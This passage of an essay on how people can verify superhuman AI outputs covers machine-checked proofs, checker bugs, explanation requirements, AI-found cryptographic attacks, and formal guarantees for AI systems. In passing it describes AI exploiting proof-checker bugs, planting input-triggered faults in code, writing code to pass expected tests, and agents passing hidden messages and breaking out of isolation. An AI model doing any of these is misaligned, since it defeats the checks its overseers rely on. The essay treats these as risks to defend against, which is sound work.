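3. Two independent programs had compared the theorem that the code proves with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and found them identical.
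4. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained the proof as plain data, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with them.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it has no steps left unproved with "sorry" and no added assumptions. One checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took a little over three minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped to check an Anthropic proof. This would be a serious weakness if the checks relied on Claude's opinion, but Claude only ran programs that anyone with a large enough computer can run without it.

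Mathematicians then tried to understand the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) published a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but does not prove them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. All six checkers that Rubinstein tried accepted it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. Yet in *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

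On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. An expert had already been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that several people using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. People had been able to read Masullo's argument without being able to tell whether it was right.

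### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

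Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got through a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura described several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, found with an OpenAI system that specialises in security. The independent checker nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore adds protection, though less against an AI that searches for a proof both checkers wrongly accept than against accidental errors, which both would miss only by chance. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

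Even allowing for such bugs, this is far better evidence than an approver usually has. The Riemann proof was a superhuman output for almost everyone, but they could accept it after reading one line of mathematics if they trusted the definitions behind it.

### What an explanation adds

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has decided that correctness is not enough. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI lets people solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The public list for 2027 shows 1,665 submissions to STOC, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

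Under the new rules, nobody may submit more than five papers, and every paper is public and carries its authors' names. STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that all authors must be human and responsible for the submission. They may use AI but must disclose substantial use. Each paper also needs a 20–30 minute video in which a visible author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

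In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede give one reason to want an explanation: a proof that people can follow lets a reader see for herself that the theorem is true. A reader of the Lean certificate has to trust the checkers, the computers and whoever vetted the definitions. But mathematicians often cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, trusting a referee who is probably more likely to miss an error than six separate programs are.

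Once a proof has passed these checks, an explanation adds little evidence that it is correct, but is more useful for deciding what to do next. Somebody who understands a proof may see that it also solves a different problem, or that one assumption is unnecessary. An AI could look for such extensions too, but people still have to decide which are worth having. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his field to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing. The incentives may be moving the other way. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that researchers were using Lean to claim theorems before writing them up in a way people could understand.

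Most STOC papers come without a machine-checked proof. For these papers, an explanation is also some evidence of correctness, since an author who cannot say why a step works may not have noticed that it fails. The rule is feasible. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching all 1,665 once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. A live interview would be a better test of understanding, though, because an author can memorize an AI-written script and viewers cannot question a recording.

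An organisation could likewise require its approvers to explain an output before they sign. This would expose shallow reviews that a signature alone would hide. It would also hold back correct outputs that nobody can yet explain, as was largely the case with the Riemann proof in November. That delay is reasonable at a conference, where the purpose is to explain things, but a hospital would have less reason to delay a proven method of preventing infections.

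### Checking by attack

Many claims have no complete proof, and people test them by trying to disprove them. Cryptographers can often show that breaking a code would mean solving some mathematical problem, but they usually cannot prove that the problem is hard. Their confidence comes partly from years of failed attacks.

HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review but had not yet been deployed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps of computation, that leaves about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Ivezic reports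 that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of security, and experts can check an attack even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Failed attacks prove much less, because the result depends on the attacker's ability. HAWK resisted its reviewers for two years before a stronger attacker arrived. An approver who relies on trials should therefore use the most capable attacker available and repeat the trial when a better one appears. If an AI designed the code, it might know of an attack that every available tester would miss.

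### Tests and proofs for software

Software tests have the same weakness. In 2006, for example, the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search program he had written for Java's standard library contained a bug that had gone unnoticed for about nine years. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding half the list and repeating. Bloch's program found the middle by adding two positions together, and the sum could be too large for the computer to store if the list had more than about a billion items, which nobody had tested.

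A deliberate fault is even harder to find. If an AI writes a program that misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, a trillion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 million chance of including that number. An AI can also write code to pass the tests it expects, as the models trained by Wen and colleagues did.

A proof covers every possible input. Lean's website shows a binary search with a machine-checked theorem that if the list is sorted and the search finds nothing, the number is not in the part searched. The theorem serves as a specification, a precise statement of what an output must do or must never do. It would be a poor specification on its own, because a program that always claimed to have found the number in the first position would never report finding nothing, and so would satisfy it. The specification must also require that any position the program reports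 holds the number.

Until recently, proofs like this took too much work for most software. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

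The same ability now produces verified programs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. If standard set theory is consistent, the proof rules out programming mistakes that would let the checker accept a false theorem. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The proof does not cover the compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions, or the software the checker runs on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method, since a fault in one compiler is unlikely to appear in the other.

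A proof checker is unusually well suited to formal verification because a mathematician can define exactly what the checker must never do. Few people could define that for a payroll system or a hospital's rota.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the idea to AI systems that act in the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

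For an AI that controls an insulin pump, for example, the world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification is that blood sugar must never fall below a safe minimum, and the verifier proves that the AI's doses meet this requirement for any meal within a stated range. A doctor could approve the model and the specification without following the AI's method or the proof.

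But a pump that never gave any insulin would also meet this specification, and the patient could die of high blood sugar. The doctor has to add an upper limit. The world model may be incomplete as well. If it leaves out alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, the proof says nothing about a patient who has been drinking. Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of harm within the model, and δ the probability that the model omits something important. Then:

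P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, the doctor can only be sure that the risk is no more than about one in a hundred. She needs a better model rather than a more precise proof, and a proof cannot show whether a model has left something out.

Such omissions have caused failures in practice. The programmer Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, but it contained the same bug as Bloch's because the proof assumed that computer numbers could grow without limit. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). False assumptions caused the bugs, mostly assumptions about how verified code would interact with the unverified code around it.

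Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argued in 2024 that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in this way, such as the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues hope AI can help write the models, which people would then audit. But a finance ministry might find a superhuman AI's model of the economy over ten years as hard to audit as the plan it was supposed to check.

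### Fairness in exact terms

Some goals have too many exact definitions. Suppose software flags prisoners as likely to reoffend, and two groups of 100 prisoners differ in how many do:

| | Reoffend | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Flags that are correct | Non-reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% | 30% |
| Group B | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% | 7.5% |

The software's flags are equally reliable in both groups, which makes it fair by one definition. It is very unfair by another, because a prisoner in Group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can have equally reliable flags and the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups. A proof assistant could verify her theorem and confirm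 that a program meets whichever definition a parole board selects, but the board still has to select one and defend it to the prisoners.

### Narrow guarantees

Defenders of formal methods can accept all of this and reply that a partial guarantee can still be worth having. They can prove limits on what a system is able to reach without judging whether its work is good.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a US military research project that tried this on an unmanned helicopter. Its engineers ran the helicopter's software on seL4, a small operating system core with a machine-checked proof that programs can't interfere with one another except through permitted channels. Professional attackers were then given control of one non-critical part of the computer and six weeks to break into the rest. They failed, and the proof had not required anyone to predict what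 they would try.

A human approver may catch fewer errors as an AI gets better at persuading her, but a machine-checked proof that a barrier holds covers every program that could run behind it, including one written by a superhuman AI. To get past the barrier, the AI would have to exploit something the proof doesn't model, such as a hardware fault or an employee willing to open it.

If OpenAI had tried to prove that its agents could not pass information to one another, it would have had to look more closely at their isolation before they broke into Hugging Face. The proof would have failed because the agents could leave messages in the shared software store. Somebody would still have had to think of asking for that proof. Similarly, a finance ministry could demand proof that its AI planner cannot move public money or alter the unemployment figures. The minister would then know that the planner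 could affect the economy only through plans she had approved, though she would still have to decide which plans to approve.
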